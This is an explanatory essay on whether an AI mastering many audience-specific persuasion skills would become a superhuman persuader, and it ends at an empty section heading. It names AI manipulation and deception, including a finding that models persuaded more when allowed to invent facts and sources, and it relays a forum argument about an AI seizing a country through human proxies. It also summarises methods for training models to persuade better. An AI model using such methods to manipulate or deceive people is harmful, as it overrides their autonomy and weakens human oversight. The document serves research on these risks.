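# Whether mastering every audience-specific persuasion skill adds up to general superhuman persuasion

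## Persuasion, audiences and persuasive skill

Superhuman persuasion is the supposed ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe or do, by communicating with them, better than any human can. People who expect it tend to speak of persuasion as a single ability that a machine could have more or less of. On a rival view, persuasion is instead a great many separate skills, such as talking teenagers out of smoking or talking shareholders into a merger. If that is right, it isn't obvious whether a machine that mastered all of them would have a general power to persuade or only a collection of skills that each work on one audience.

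### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "superhuman persuasion" became current through a social media post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 25 October 2023. Altman expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". He did not define the phrase in the post. The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with a count of 3.7 million views.

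Fox News collected reactions about a week later, and the people it asked were talking about different things. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, expected AI to learn which content works, how often and when. He denied that it would discover a subliminal code for turning people into "mindless zombies". Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group, thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human. Phil Siegel, the founder of a preparedness centre, thought some AI was there already.

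### What counts as persuasion

The confusion persisted three years later. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), an essay on how seriously people take future AI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about those who doubt that an advanced system could be very persuasive. One commenter admitted to having been one of them. For a year and a half, the commenter had believed that superhuman persuasion could not exist unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. The commenter had pictured only "normal talking but magically I agree with the AI", and conceded after a friend explained that blackmail, bribery and deception counted as well.

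The commenter's change of mind is odd because they had learned nothing new about talking. They had only broadened the word "persuasion" to include methods that everybody already knows work. Anyone with enough money can get most people to do most small things, and a bribe is worth the same whether a human or a machine offers it. Blackmail likewise works because of the secret. If these methods count, the claim about superhuman persuasion becomes a dull one about how much money and how many secrets a machine can obtain. Another commenter in the thread, who believed in superhuman persuasion, replied that they had meant ordinary talking all along.

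From here on, persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, rather than by paying, threatening or drugging them.

This is close to the textbook notion. Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?* (2021), takes from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe five features that clear cases of persuasion share: the attempt succeeds, the persuader intends it, the other person has some freedom to refuse, the influence runs through communication, and it changes a state of mind (which may or may not lead to action). Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, call the last feature "private acceptance". A juror who is bribed to acquit but still thinks the defendant guilty has not been persuaded.

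Threats can be hard to distinguish from persuasion because people make them in words. Worthington gives the borderline example of a student who tells a roommate to lend a textbook or face eviction. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents influence one another, has a test that settles most such cases. A persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, while a coercer threatens and imposes costs, and so changes the incentives attached to the target's options. By that test, a doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer is persuading, because the cancer does not depend on the doctor, but the student who threatens eviction is coercing. Bribery also changes incentives, but with a reward instead of a cost.

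Researchers disagree about whether deception is part of persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* treats it as a separate capability because a deceiver must also spot what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This definition includes manipulation, which is the harmful kind of persuasion that subverts honesty and autonomy, but excludes coercion.

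The wider definition of persuasion, which includes deception, suits this dispute better because a lie is still talk and because experiments cannot easily exclude lies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted the fact-checkable claims that human and AI persuaders made in online conversations. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups of persuaders in how far they changed people's views, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the partner had made things up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared four ways of instructing a model to write an argument in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), and the most persuasive one let the model invent facts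 and sources. The limits of honest persuasion alone should be lower, or at best the same, since a persuader who may lie can also choose not to.

The remaining case is hypnosis, which is a kind of talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) says popular accounts have almost certainly "wildly exaggerated" how well it works, so counting it as persuasion makes little difference.

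Persuasive skill is the ability to persuade people in the way one intends, so accidental influence is little evidence of how skilled a persuader could become. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Accidental influence may well be the larger social problem.

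### Cases, skills and ceilings

A case is one audience paired with one issue or request, such as retired voters and a housing policy. Changing either part of the pair makes a new case, such as the same voters and a new phone contract, or young renters and the same housing policy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Aristotle described rhetoric as the capacity to discern what could persuade "in any given case", and then sorted speeches by who is listening and what they have to decide. An assembly judges whether a future course of action will help or harm the city, while a jury judges whether somebody did something in the past and whether it was just. Each kind of speech needs its own premises, and Aristotle added chapters on how the young, the old and the wealthy differ in their emotional responses. He also thought that some kinds of argument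 serve every sort of speech, so he only partly supports the view that persuasion is many skills.

A persuasive skill is the ability to persuade one kind of audience on one kind of issue. A charity canvasser, a trial lawyer and a car salesman all persuade for a living, but each would probably fail at the others' work, at least at first. The canvasser has perhaps a minute on the doorstep with a stranger who was busy with something else. The lawyer has days with jurors who must listen, but an opponent answers every point and a judge rules on what the jurors may hear. The salesman has a customer who walked in already wanting a car. The lawyer's patient ordering of evidence would take too long on a doorstep, and the salesman's best tools, the test drive and the discount that ends on Friday, are no use in court. The canvasser knows how to get somebody in a hurry to agree to something small, but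 would have little idea how to persuade a jury over four days.

The specialist in a given case is the human persuader who does best in it. How finely to divide the cases is partly a matter of choice. Retired voters are an audience, but so are retired voters who own their homes and, at the limit, one retired voter on a particular afternoon. If one person counts a dozen persuasive skills and another counts thousands, they may only be dividing the cases differently.

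The ceiling of a case is the largest effect that any persuader, however skilled, could have in it by permitted means. "Permitted means" rules out money, threats and drugs, and also limits the channel and the time allowed. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* illustrates the effect of such limits with chess, where a program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces. Similarly, a very capable AI that can say only 500 words might struggle to talk an ordinary person into something terrible. The ceiling may be much higher if the same AI has a month of daily conversation.

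Nobody has ever observed a ceiling. An experiment records what particular persuaders managed, and that is a lower bound on what was possible.

### How researchers measure an effect

The persuasive effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good model of how to measure it. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control conversation in which a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants then gave their ratings again. The effect is the difference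 in final ratings between the persuasion and control groups, in percentage points, after a statistical adjustment for each person's initial ratings.

Suppose a council wants to build flats on a car park, and 400 retired voters join a study. Researchers randomly assign 200 of them to talk with a campaigner and the other 200 to chat about gardening. Average support for the flats starts at 40 in both groups, then rises to 49 in the campaigner's group and 42 in the gardening group. The campaigner's effect is 49 − 42 = 7 percentage points.

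A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the campaigner with 9 points. Two of those points arose because people's answers shift when they are asked the same question twice, perhaps because they have thought about it in between or want to seem open-minded. The control conversation measures that shift, and random assignment is meant to ensure that the people who met the campaigner were not more persuadable to begin with.

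In the Anthropic study, people rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. As a control, other participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. This rules out careless answering but does less to rule out politeness, because someone who would shift their rating by a point to be polite about regulating AI companions may not do so about a fact like that.

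An average effect of 7 points across 200 voters could mean that all of them moved by 7 points, or that 28 moved by 50 and the rest did not move. These are quite different results for a council vote, but the average is the same in both cases, so a 7-point effect does not mean that 7% of people changed their minds.

The ordinary people whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited online to act as persuaders had an average effect of 4.7 points. The same method can also measure effects on behaviour. In a later experiment, the team gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to a children's charity, so one percentage point was worth one penny. The size of an effect also depends on when it is measured. When the researchers went back to participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to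 distinguish from zero. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Suppose the best human campaigner in the country, the specialist for retired voters and car parks, would have scored 10 in the invented study. If the ceiling is 12, a machine could beat the specialist by at most two points. If the ceiling is 45, it could win by as many as 35. The study is consistent with either ceiling.

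### The premise and the question

On the view that persuasion is many skills, what moves one audience on one issue is a poor guide to what will move another, so a persuader has to master each kind of case more or less separately. This view has some support even among people who talk as if persuasion were one skill. The Anthropic study calls persuasion "a general skill" but also says, "What one person finds convincing, another may dismiss." Mowshowitz reports the objection that "context matters for persuasion" but thinks people make far too much of it. The strict version of the view is probably too strong, but both sides of the dispute accept it for argument's sake.

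The two sides disagree about whether the long list of skills is reassuring. One says it is not, because a single system could acquire them all. The other replies that the audience and the issue limit what each skill can achieve, and that having every skill raises none of those limits. If one system equalled or beat the specialist in every case, how much more could it get people to believe or do than those specialists, each working on their own case, already can?

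## The argument that one system could master every skill

A person who is superb at persuading teenagers is rarely also superb at persuading shareholders and jurors, because a career is too short to learn all of these skills. A machine might not have that limit, and the aggregation argument is that the number of skills is therefore not reassuring.

### Where the argument comes from

The shortest version of this argument comes from the commenter under *The Three AI Pills* who believed in superhuman persuasion, by which they meant ordinary talking. The commenter wrote that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already have an almost magical effect on certain listeners. Each may fail with most people, but "most people are susceptible to someone". A persuader with the "convex hull" of human ability, roughly the combined abilities of all these people, would therefore succeed most of the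 time. In the essay itself, Mowshowitz makes a similar claim about thinking in general, that a machine with every human mental ability, running faster and in parallel, would outdo everybody.

The blogger Scott Alexander had made much the same case a year earlier in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on a scenario of rapid AI progress that Alexander helped write. Alexander lists several kinds of top persuader, including Bill Clinton the charmer, Otto von Bismarck the statesman and Taylor Swift the celebrity, and argues that a superintelligence could at least "combine all of these skills". To readers who think themselves immune to charisma, Alexander replies that somebody who would never have fallen for Steve Jobs would have fallen for someone else, perhaps a favourite writer admired for thinking clearly. Alexander also expects AI to surpass the best humans, but for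 a separate reason, which concerns where the upper limits of persuasive skill lie.

Another version of the argument comes from a forum thread about whether superhuman persuasion exists. A commenter imagined an AI only slightly more persuasive and more reliable than the human best suited to each target. The AI could persuade many people one by one until it had reached a good part of a community, whose members would then spread and enforce the new view among themselves. The commenter doubted that anyone could reliably overpower a particular person by talking, so most of the danger in this version comes from the number of people persuaded.

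### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Persuasion consists of many skills, each suited to one kind of audience and one kind of issue.
2. In most cases some human, the specialist, has the relevant skill to a high degree.
3. No human has more than a few of these skills.
4. A single AI system could acquire all of them, each at the specialist's level.
5. The system could recognise which skill a case calls for, and use it.

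Therefore the system would be a better persuader than any human, even though persuasion is not one ability.

The opening premise is the sceptics' own, so they can hardly object to it. The argument requires only that one machine copy what various people can already do, and the machine doesn't have to be better than the best human at any single skill.

Whether a system could acquire the skills depends mostly on how it would learn them, but also on whether a skill can be separated from the person who has it. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI and political power, doubted that this is always possible. Words that work for a big, scary-looking man are probably different from those that work for a small child, or for a speaker the listener believes is an AI. If a retired teacher persuades her neighbours partly because she taught half of their children, a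 system that learned her every phrase would still lack her history with them. It could pretend to be her in a text conversation, but it might be found out.

The ability to recognise which skill to use is easier to overlook, and the short statements of the argument leave it out. A system that had mastered every skill but couldn't tell which one suited its audience wouldn't be much better at persuasion than a system with only one.

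### Four senses of "superhuman"

The conclusion is also vague. "A better persuader than any human" could mean any of these:

- *Superhuman on average*: across a given range of cases, the system's average effect is larger than that of any single human.
- *Level with every specialist*: in each case, the system does at least as well as the human who is best at that case.
- *Ahead of every specialist*: in each case, the system does better than that human.
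- *Irresistible*: the system can persuade anyone of anything.

If the premises are true, the system matches every specialist and is superhuman on average, because no human is the specialist for every audience. But since all its skills are copies of human ones, the premises do not imply that it surpasses any specialist in their own specialty, let alone that it is irresistible. If the best trial lawyer alive can win over three sceptical jurors in ten, a perfect copy of that lawyer's skill would win over the same number.

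Even if a system outperformed every specialist, the effect could be small or large, depending on the margin. Suppose the best human scammer fools 2% of targets. A machine that fools 3% and one that fools 30% would both be better than the scammer, but only the second would change how people have to live.

People who discuss the subject slide between these senses, often without noticing. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, put "Superpersuasion" in the title of issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, which reported that AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. Those experiments compared the systems with particular human experts, and none of the systems was irresistible. The believer under *The Three AI Pills* complained of sceptics who refute the idea of persuading "literally anyone of literally anything" and then act as though they had refuted everything milder.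 The former sceptic in the thread answered that many people honestly assume "super" means being able to persuade anyone of anything. Believers can make the opposite mistake by establishing that a system would be superhuman on average and then discussing the consequences as if nobody could refuse it.

### A worked example

Suppose the council that wants to build flats on a car park now needs signatures on a petition. The town has three audiences of equal size: retired voters, young renters and shopkeepers. Nobody signs without being asked, so the share of people who sign is also the persuasive effect. Three people in town are each good at persuading one audience. A retired teacher gets 60% of the retired voters to sign, a tenants' organiser gets 50% of the renters, and a market trader gets 40% of the shopkeepers. Each of them gets only 10% of the other two audiences.

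| Percentage who sign | Retired voters | Young renters | Shopkeepers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher | 60 | 10 | 10 | 27 |
| Tenants' organiser | 10 | 50 | 10 | 23 |
| Market trader | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| System with all three skills, always choosing the right one | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| System choosing the right one 80% of the time | 50 | 42 | 34 | 42 |
| System choosing at random | 27 | 23 | 20 | 23 |

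The system that always chooses correctly gets half the town to sign, nearly twice the teacher's 27%, which makes it superhuman on average. But it only matches each specialist on that specialist's own audience. It never gets more than 60% of any audience to sign, and among the retired voters it gets the same share as the teacher.

This holds whatever numbers are chosen. The system's average is the average of the highest figure in each column. That figure is never lower than the teacher's, the organiser's or the trader's, so the system's average cannot be lower than any of theirs. It equals a person's average only if that person is best, or joint best, with every audience.

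The system gains more when the humans are more specialised. Suppose the teacher were good with everybody and scored 60, 45 and 35. Her average would be 47, and a system with all the skills would beat it by only three points. Sceptics find it reassuring that persuasion is many separate skills, but this view strengthens this part of the aggregation argument, because the more separate the skills are, the further a system that had all of them would outperform any one person on average.

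### Why "convex hull" is the wrong picture

In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three points, it is a filled-in triangle. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, such as half of one and a quarter of each of the others.

Each persuader in the example is a point with three coordinates. The teacher is (60, 10, 10), the organiser (10, 50, 10) and the trader (10, 10, 40). A mixture of them is a persuader who acts like the teacher on some occasions and like the organiser or the trader on others, in fixed proportions, regardless of who is listening. Equal proportions give the bottom row of the table, which averages 23. No other proportions can raise the average above the teacher's 27, because the mixture's average is a weighted average of 27, 23 and 20. If the commenter's phrase were taken literally,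 pooling the skills would give a persuader no better on average than the best single human.

The system that scores (60, 50, 40) lies well outside the triangle. It achieves those scores by identifying its audience and using the best skill for that audience. The commenter needed the highest figure in each column, which mathematicians call the pointwise maximum or upper envelope, and probably meant that.

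The phrase could also mean mixing skills within a single conversation, such as the teacher's patience and the trader's jokes. That blend might work better on shopkeepers than anything the trader does alone, or it might come across as odd and work worse. Averaging the effects of the separate skills wouldn't predict the result, so somebody would have to test the blend. If some blends did beat the specialists, the system would be ahead of them in those cases, but that advantage wouldn't follow from having the separate skills alone.

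### Recognising which skill to use

A system that chooses correctly 80% of the time, and gets 10% of people to sign when it chooses wrongly, gets an average of 42% to sign (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). This is still far better than the teacher's average, but the system's results with the three audiences fall to 50%, 42% and 34%, each below the specialist's. A modest error rate is therefore enough to stop the system from matching every specialist, though it is still easily superhuman on average. In this example, the system beats the teacher's average as long as it chooses correctly more than about 42% of the time.

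Mistakes could also do more harm than the example assumes. A renter who gets the speech meant for pensioners may feel patronised and refuse immediately. If every wrong choice yielded nothing, the average would be 40, and the system would have to choose correctly more than 53% of the time to beat the teacher.

Human specialists mostly avoid the problem by choosing their audiences, as the car salesman does by waiting in a showroom. A sceptic in the forum thread on whether superhuman persuasion exists claimed that, beyond a fairly low level of skill, the best predictors of a salesperson's success are finding the right audience and making a lot of attempts. If so, a good part of what looks like skill in the best human persuaders is a good match between persuader and audience. A system that has to talk to whoever turns up must match its approach to each person, using whatever it can learn about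 them.

People who believe in superhuman persuasion expect AI to be good at tailoring arguments to its audience. A contributor to the forum discussion *My brush with superhuman persuasion* thought it trivial that AI would become vastly superhuman, because it could find out each person's secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that, with a good enough simulation of a person, the system could test many arguments on it first, or map in advance which arguments work on which "bins of people". Both methods rely on telling people apart, and neither commenter assumes that the system knows any argument a human could not have made.

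### How finely to divide the audience

The limit of 60% among retired voters holds only while the system treats them as a single audience. The teacher fails to persuade 40% of them. The organiser and the trader would each have persuaded 10% of the retired voters, but using them raises the limit only if some of those voters are among the 40% the teacher misses.

If the teacher persuades all of those people anyway, dividing the audience further gains nothing. Suppose instead that each of the three specialists persuades different retired voters. A system that could tell which approach works on each person, and use it, would get 60 + 10 + 10 = 80% of the retired voters to sign. By the same method, it would get 70% of the renters and 60% of the shopkeepers, for an average of 70%.

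The claim that most people are susceptible to someone means that few people resist every persuader. This may well be true for some requests but not others. Many people who would ignore one charity canvasser would give to another. On a question like abortion, the people who resist the best persuader may also resist all the others, in which case adding more persuaders would convince hardly anyone new.

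Even with no overlap, the system only matches the specialists. If a retired voter responds only to the trader, the trader is the specialist for that voter, and the system does what the trader would have done. None of the three can persuade the other 20% of retired voters, so neither can the system. Choosing the right approach is also harder than before, because the system can easily see that someone is retired but not so easily that they would sign for a market trader and not for a teacher.

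Dividing audiences more finely also makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. If 100 equally good canvassers each visit 50 households, and one household in five signs on average, the typical canvasser collects ten signatures. The luckiest will probably collect about 17, an apparent success rate of 34%. Adding up the best record for each kind of household will therefore greatly overstate how well a pooled persuader could perform.

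The same caution applies to famous examples. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that if Lenin or Napoleon could take over a country, a superintelligent AI could do so through human proxies. To the objection that such men were lucky, it replies that they were not only lucky, since Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, and that an AI could back several proxies at once and drop those who made no progress. This is a fair reply about the chance of taking power, because more attempts make success more likely. But it does little to show that Lenin had a skill that would work again on a different crowd, and the aggregation argument needs repeatable skills.

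### Individuals and teams

The council could get half the signatures without the system by sending the teacher to the retired voters, the organiser to the renters and the trader to the shopkeepers. Their average would be 50, the same as the system's. If 20% of the addresses go to the wrong person, the team's average falls to 42, again the same as the system's.

The argument therefore supports an advantage over individuals. Humans long ago made up for the narrowness of individual skill by forming political parties, advertising agencies and law firms, and a system that matches every specialist matches an ideal organisation of this kind. This may reassure people who fear a persuader unlike anything in history, though it shouldn't reassure them too much, since well-run parties and religions have changed history.

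Real teams fall short of the ideal because specialists disagree, get tired, want to be paid and may not know what a colleague has already said. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspected that even five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they could trust one another completely through a shared intermediary. The commenter gave the example of going viral on social media, which takes technical skill to work out how a platform's algorithm ranks posts and social skill to exploit it, and one person rarely has both.

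Speed is another difference. If each audience has 10,000 people and each specialist can hold 20 conversations a day, the team needs 500 working days, about two years, to collect its 15,000 signatures. A system that can hold thousands of conversations at once might collect them in a day. Each resident is no more likely to sign, but having the signatures sooner could change the outcome of a council vote next month.

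### What the developers' safety frameworks measure

AI companies have had to decide what level of persuasive ability would count as dangerous. They do this in safety frameworks, which describe how capable a model must be before the company adds safeguards or halts work on it.

Two months after Altman's post about superhuman persuasion, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) offered something close to a definition of it. The document graded persuasion from low to critical, and its persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering. A model at the medium level could match typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At the high level, it would match a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not explain. At the critical level, it could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural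 interest. OpenAI described only this level as superhuman.

OpenAI thus kept the word for something just short of irresistible. Neither the town's system, which half the residents turn down when it asks for a signature, nor a system five points ahead of every specialist would be near that level. Both might well reach the high level, which requires a model only to match one very effective human and is the closest to being superhuman on average. If a model was still at the high level once safeguards were in place, OpenAI could continue developing it but could not release it. At the critical level, OpenAI had to stop development as well.

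The grades also accounted for the comparison with teams. OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the quality of human content that a model could match at almost no cost. It compared a medium-level model to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", so a model could cause concern without being better than anyone at persuasion.

OpenAI soon stopped tracking persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that persuasion's risks do not fit the criteria for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The framework still includes social engineering, but only as part of a research category about models that carry out long tasks on their own. Constantin (2026)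 reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework again.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and is reasonably likely to add to severe harm as a result. Google calls the level exploratory. It measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, and the experiments that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March likewise include a comparison group that gets no AI.

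Google's definition does not involve a comparison with human persuaders, so it uses none of the four senses of "superhuman". A model worse than every specialist could reach the level if it spoke to millions of people whom no specialist would have had time for. Being better than every specialist at selling phone contracts would not qualify a model, however large the margin.

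## How a system would acquire the skills

The aggregation argument depends on one system being able to learn every persuasive skill as well as the specialist who has it. This is easier to believe if the list of skills is short and practice takes few resources, and harder if each kind of audience and issue requires separate training.

### How many skills there are

Advertisers, social movements and religions already divide people into groups and speak to each group differently. The forum writer who compared a word-limited AI to a chess program with half its pieces doubted that going beyond about 100 such "profiles" would make much difference, reasoning that people's motivations are not that varied. The writer offered no data for the figure.

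Learning to persuade 100 audiences would be far easier than learning to persuade every person alive individually. But if the guess is right, finer tailoring gains little. In the town with the petition, the system could raise the share of retired voters who sign from 60% to 80% by finding the ones who would sign only for the organiser or the trader. Those gains would run out once the system had put everybody in the right profile. A large political party could also hire 100 specialists, so a short list narrows the system's lead over human organisations.

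The number of cases a system has to learn depends on the number of issues as well as the number of audiences. A hundred audience profiles and 700 policies make 70,000 cases, not counting other kinds of persuasion, such as selling cars. The list of cases is short only if issues also fall into a few groups, or if the same approach works on most of them.

### The objection from feedback

A chess program can practise against itself millions of times because the rules determine who won. A system learning to persuade people has no equally easy way to tell whether a retired voter, for example, has changed her mind about a car park.

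A contributor to a forum discussion of superpersuasion objected that current systems get almost no practice at dealing with people. They mostly read about people, which may teach them to predict what people will do but not how to change it. To practise, a system would need either a great many hired humans or a cheap substitute, such as other AIs to persuade. The contributor expected the humans to cost too much and the substitutes to be poor, and so expected even very advanced systems to have weak social skills. But the contributor allowed that general intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or that a system might persuade by knowing more than its listener.

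Another participant replied that AI companies' chatbots already have an enormous number of conversations about politics, some of which end with the user saying the chatbot has convinced them. This feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but it comes from unusual people. Most voters never ask a chatbot to argue with them, and those who do are already open to changing their minds.

The cost of feedback depends on how many skills a system has to learn separately. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two approaches works better on one issue, and the true difference is 2 points. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, the developer needs about 1,600 conversations with each approach for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At £1.50 a conversation, that is under £5,000. Repeating the comparison for 700 issues would take 2.2 million conversations and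 cost about £3.3 million. Repeating it for each of 100 audience profiles as well would take 220 million conversations and cost about £330 million, and testing more than two approaches would cost more.

But if the same approach is better everywhere, the developer can pool the conversations, and the first £5,000 is enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against learning case by case than against learning a general method.

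### What happened when researchers trained for persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of the question. Across its three experiments, 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants in the main conditions had a text conversation with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

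The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. Each change had its own effect, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's basic training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, freely available models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
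| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The successful method trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The system drafted several replies and sent the one with the best prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised a small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations added 0.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

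So persuasion can be scored, and a research team can afford enough scoring to improve a system. The objection is more convincing for the strongest models, which gained only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. In an earlier study that Bocconi University describes, Röttger, Tappin, Hackenburg and others had 24 models write messages of about 200 words and showed the messages to nearly 26,000 Americans. The average message moved opinion by 5.8 points, about as much as a human-written one. Larger models did better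 mainly because they more often produced a coherent message on the right topic. Based on the best-fitting curve, a model ten times larger than the biggest one tested would gain less than a point. Size seems to help somewhat more in conversation, perhaps because a model has to respond to whatever the other person brings up.

The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would produce an effect of 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who were initially opposed, the estimate was 26.1 points, against 15.2. These are large effects for one short conversation, though the participants were paid to take part.

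### One method or hundreds of skills

The predicting model learned from 56,283 conversations, an average of about 80 per issue. Most issues had fewer, because one round of conversations covered only ten issues. On the invented figures above, 80 conversations are far too few to learn what works on a single issue, so most of what the model learned must have applied to many issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that packing the conversation with checkable claims made the persuaders more effective. Across the study's eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so other things that came with the facts, such as seeming well prepared, may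 explain some of the effect. Even so, the results look much more like one method applied everywhere than like 707 skills.

The small benefit of personal information supports the same reading. Some models were given the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and some were also given the participant's age, education, party and so on. No method of using this information added as much as a full point. If people needed very different arguments, knowing more about them should have helped more. But a model with no profile can still adapt to what someone writes during the conversation. The 0.4-point gain therefore reflects only the benefit of having this information in advance, and tailoring as a whole may help more. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies with 1,788 participants in which personalised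 messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than generic ones.

A general method makes part of the aggregation argument easier to defend, since a system could become superhuman on average without learning the listed skills one by one. It gives less support to the claim that the system would match every specialist. A method can have a good average over 707 issues and still lose to the best human on fifty of them. The 707 issues are also less varied than they sound, because the request was always to agree more with a political statement at the end of a text chat, not to do something like sign a petition or buy a car.

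Some human skills also seem to transfer poorly to a machine. Two of the instructions in the *Science* study came from research on human persuaders. One told the model to practise deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views before offering any argument. The other told it to appeal to the listener's own moral values. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these methods may still work well for human persuaders, since people may see an AI as less empathic.

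The evidence on training is also mixed. Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Some texts came from a small model trained on conspiracy writing, and others from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments. The further training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Another stage, which trained the model to favor the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03. Texts from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than a neutral text.

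This is nearly the opposite of the *Science* result, where imitation did nothing and using the predicted effect on the listener helped. Both results may be right, because the studies differ in many ways, including that one used single texts and the other used conversations. Nobody yet has a method that reliably improves any given model, let alone one that brings it to the specialist's level in every case.

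### Practising on AI listeners

Dalmiere and colleagues took their persuasion data from Anthropic's 2024 study, so the ratings were already paid for. Using an AI as the listener would be cheaper still. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained models this way, using claims from debate websites and other collections. The persuader earned a reward when the AI listener moved towards the position the persuader was promoting. After training, a small model did about as well as much larger ones, and it also became more persuasive to other AI listeners.

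These skills may not carry over to people. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers found the listener's changes of mind broadly reasonable. But that doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the reviewers themselves. Cheng and You acknowledge that when Anthropic had a model score arguments for persuasiveness, its scores did not match human judgments well. Some of their material came from a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. A commenter elsewhere observed that such a forum attracts people who expect careful arguments and analogies, and that it would teach a system little about how Charles Manson built a cult.

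*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026) describes a persuader trained against one AI listener, with read-outs of the listener's internal state as feedback. Humans provide no such read-outs. The trained system persuaded that listener 52% of the time. It persuaded two listeners it hadn't been trained against 75% and 45% of the time, ahead of every untrained persuader in the comparison. The skill carried over to new listeners, but the success rate depended heavily on which listener it faced.

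*A Thousand Faces* (2026) introduced simulated listeners with life experiences to draw on. The paper's best persuasion method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three older sets of simulated listeners, but 37% of the time on the new ones. A developer who had practised only on the older sets would have thought the problem nearly solved. Being harder to persuade doesn't by itself make the new listeners more like people.

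A more careful simulator might close some of the gap. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that breaks each message into separate claims, updates the listener's beliefs by the rules of probability and then writes a reply. It also reports experiments with 171 people, in which AI persuaders changed minds in both text and speech. That sample is small for learning how people in general change their minds, and an error in the simulator would carry over into every skill learned from it.

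### Searching for the right facts

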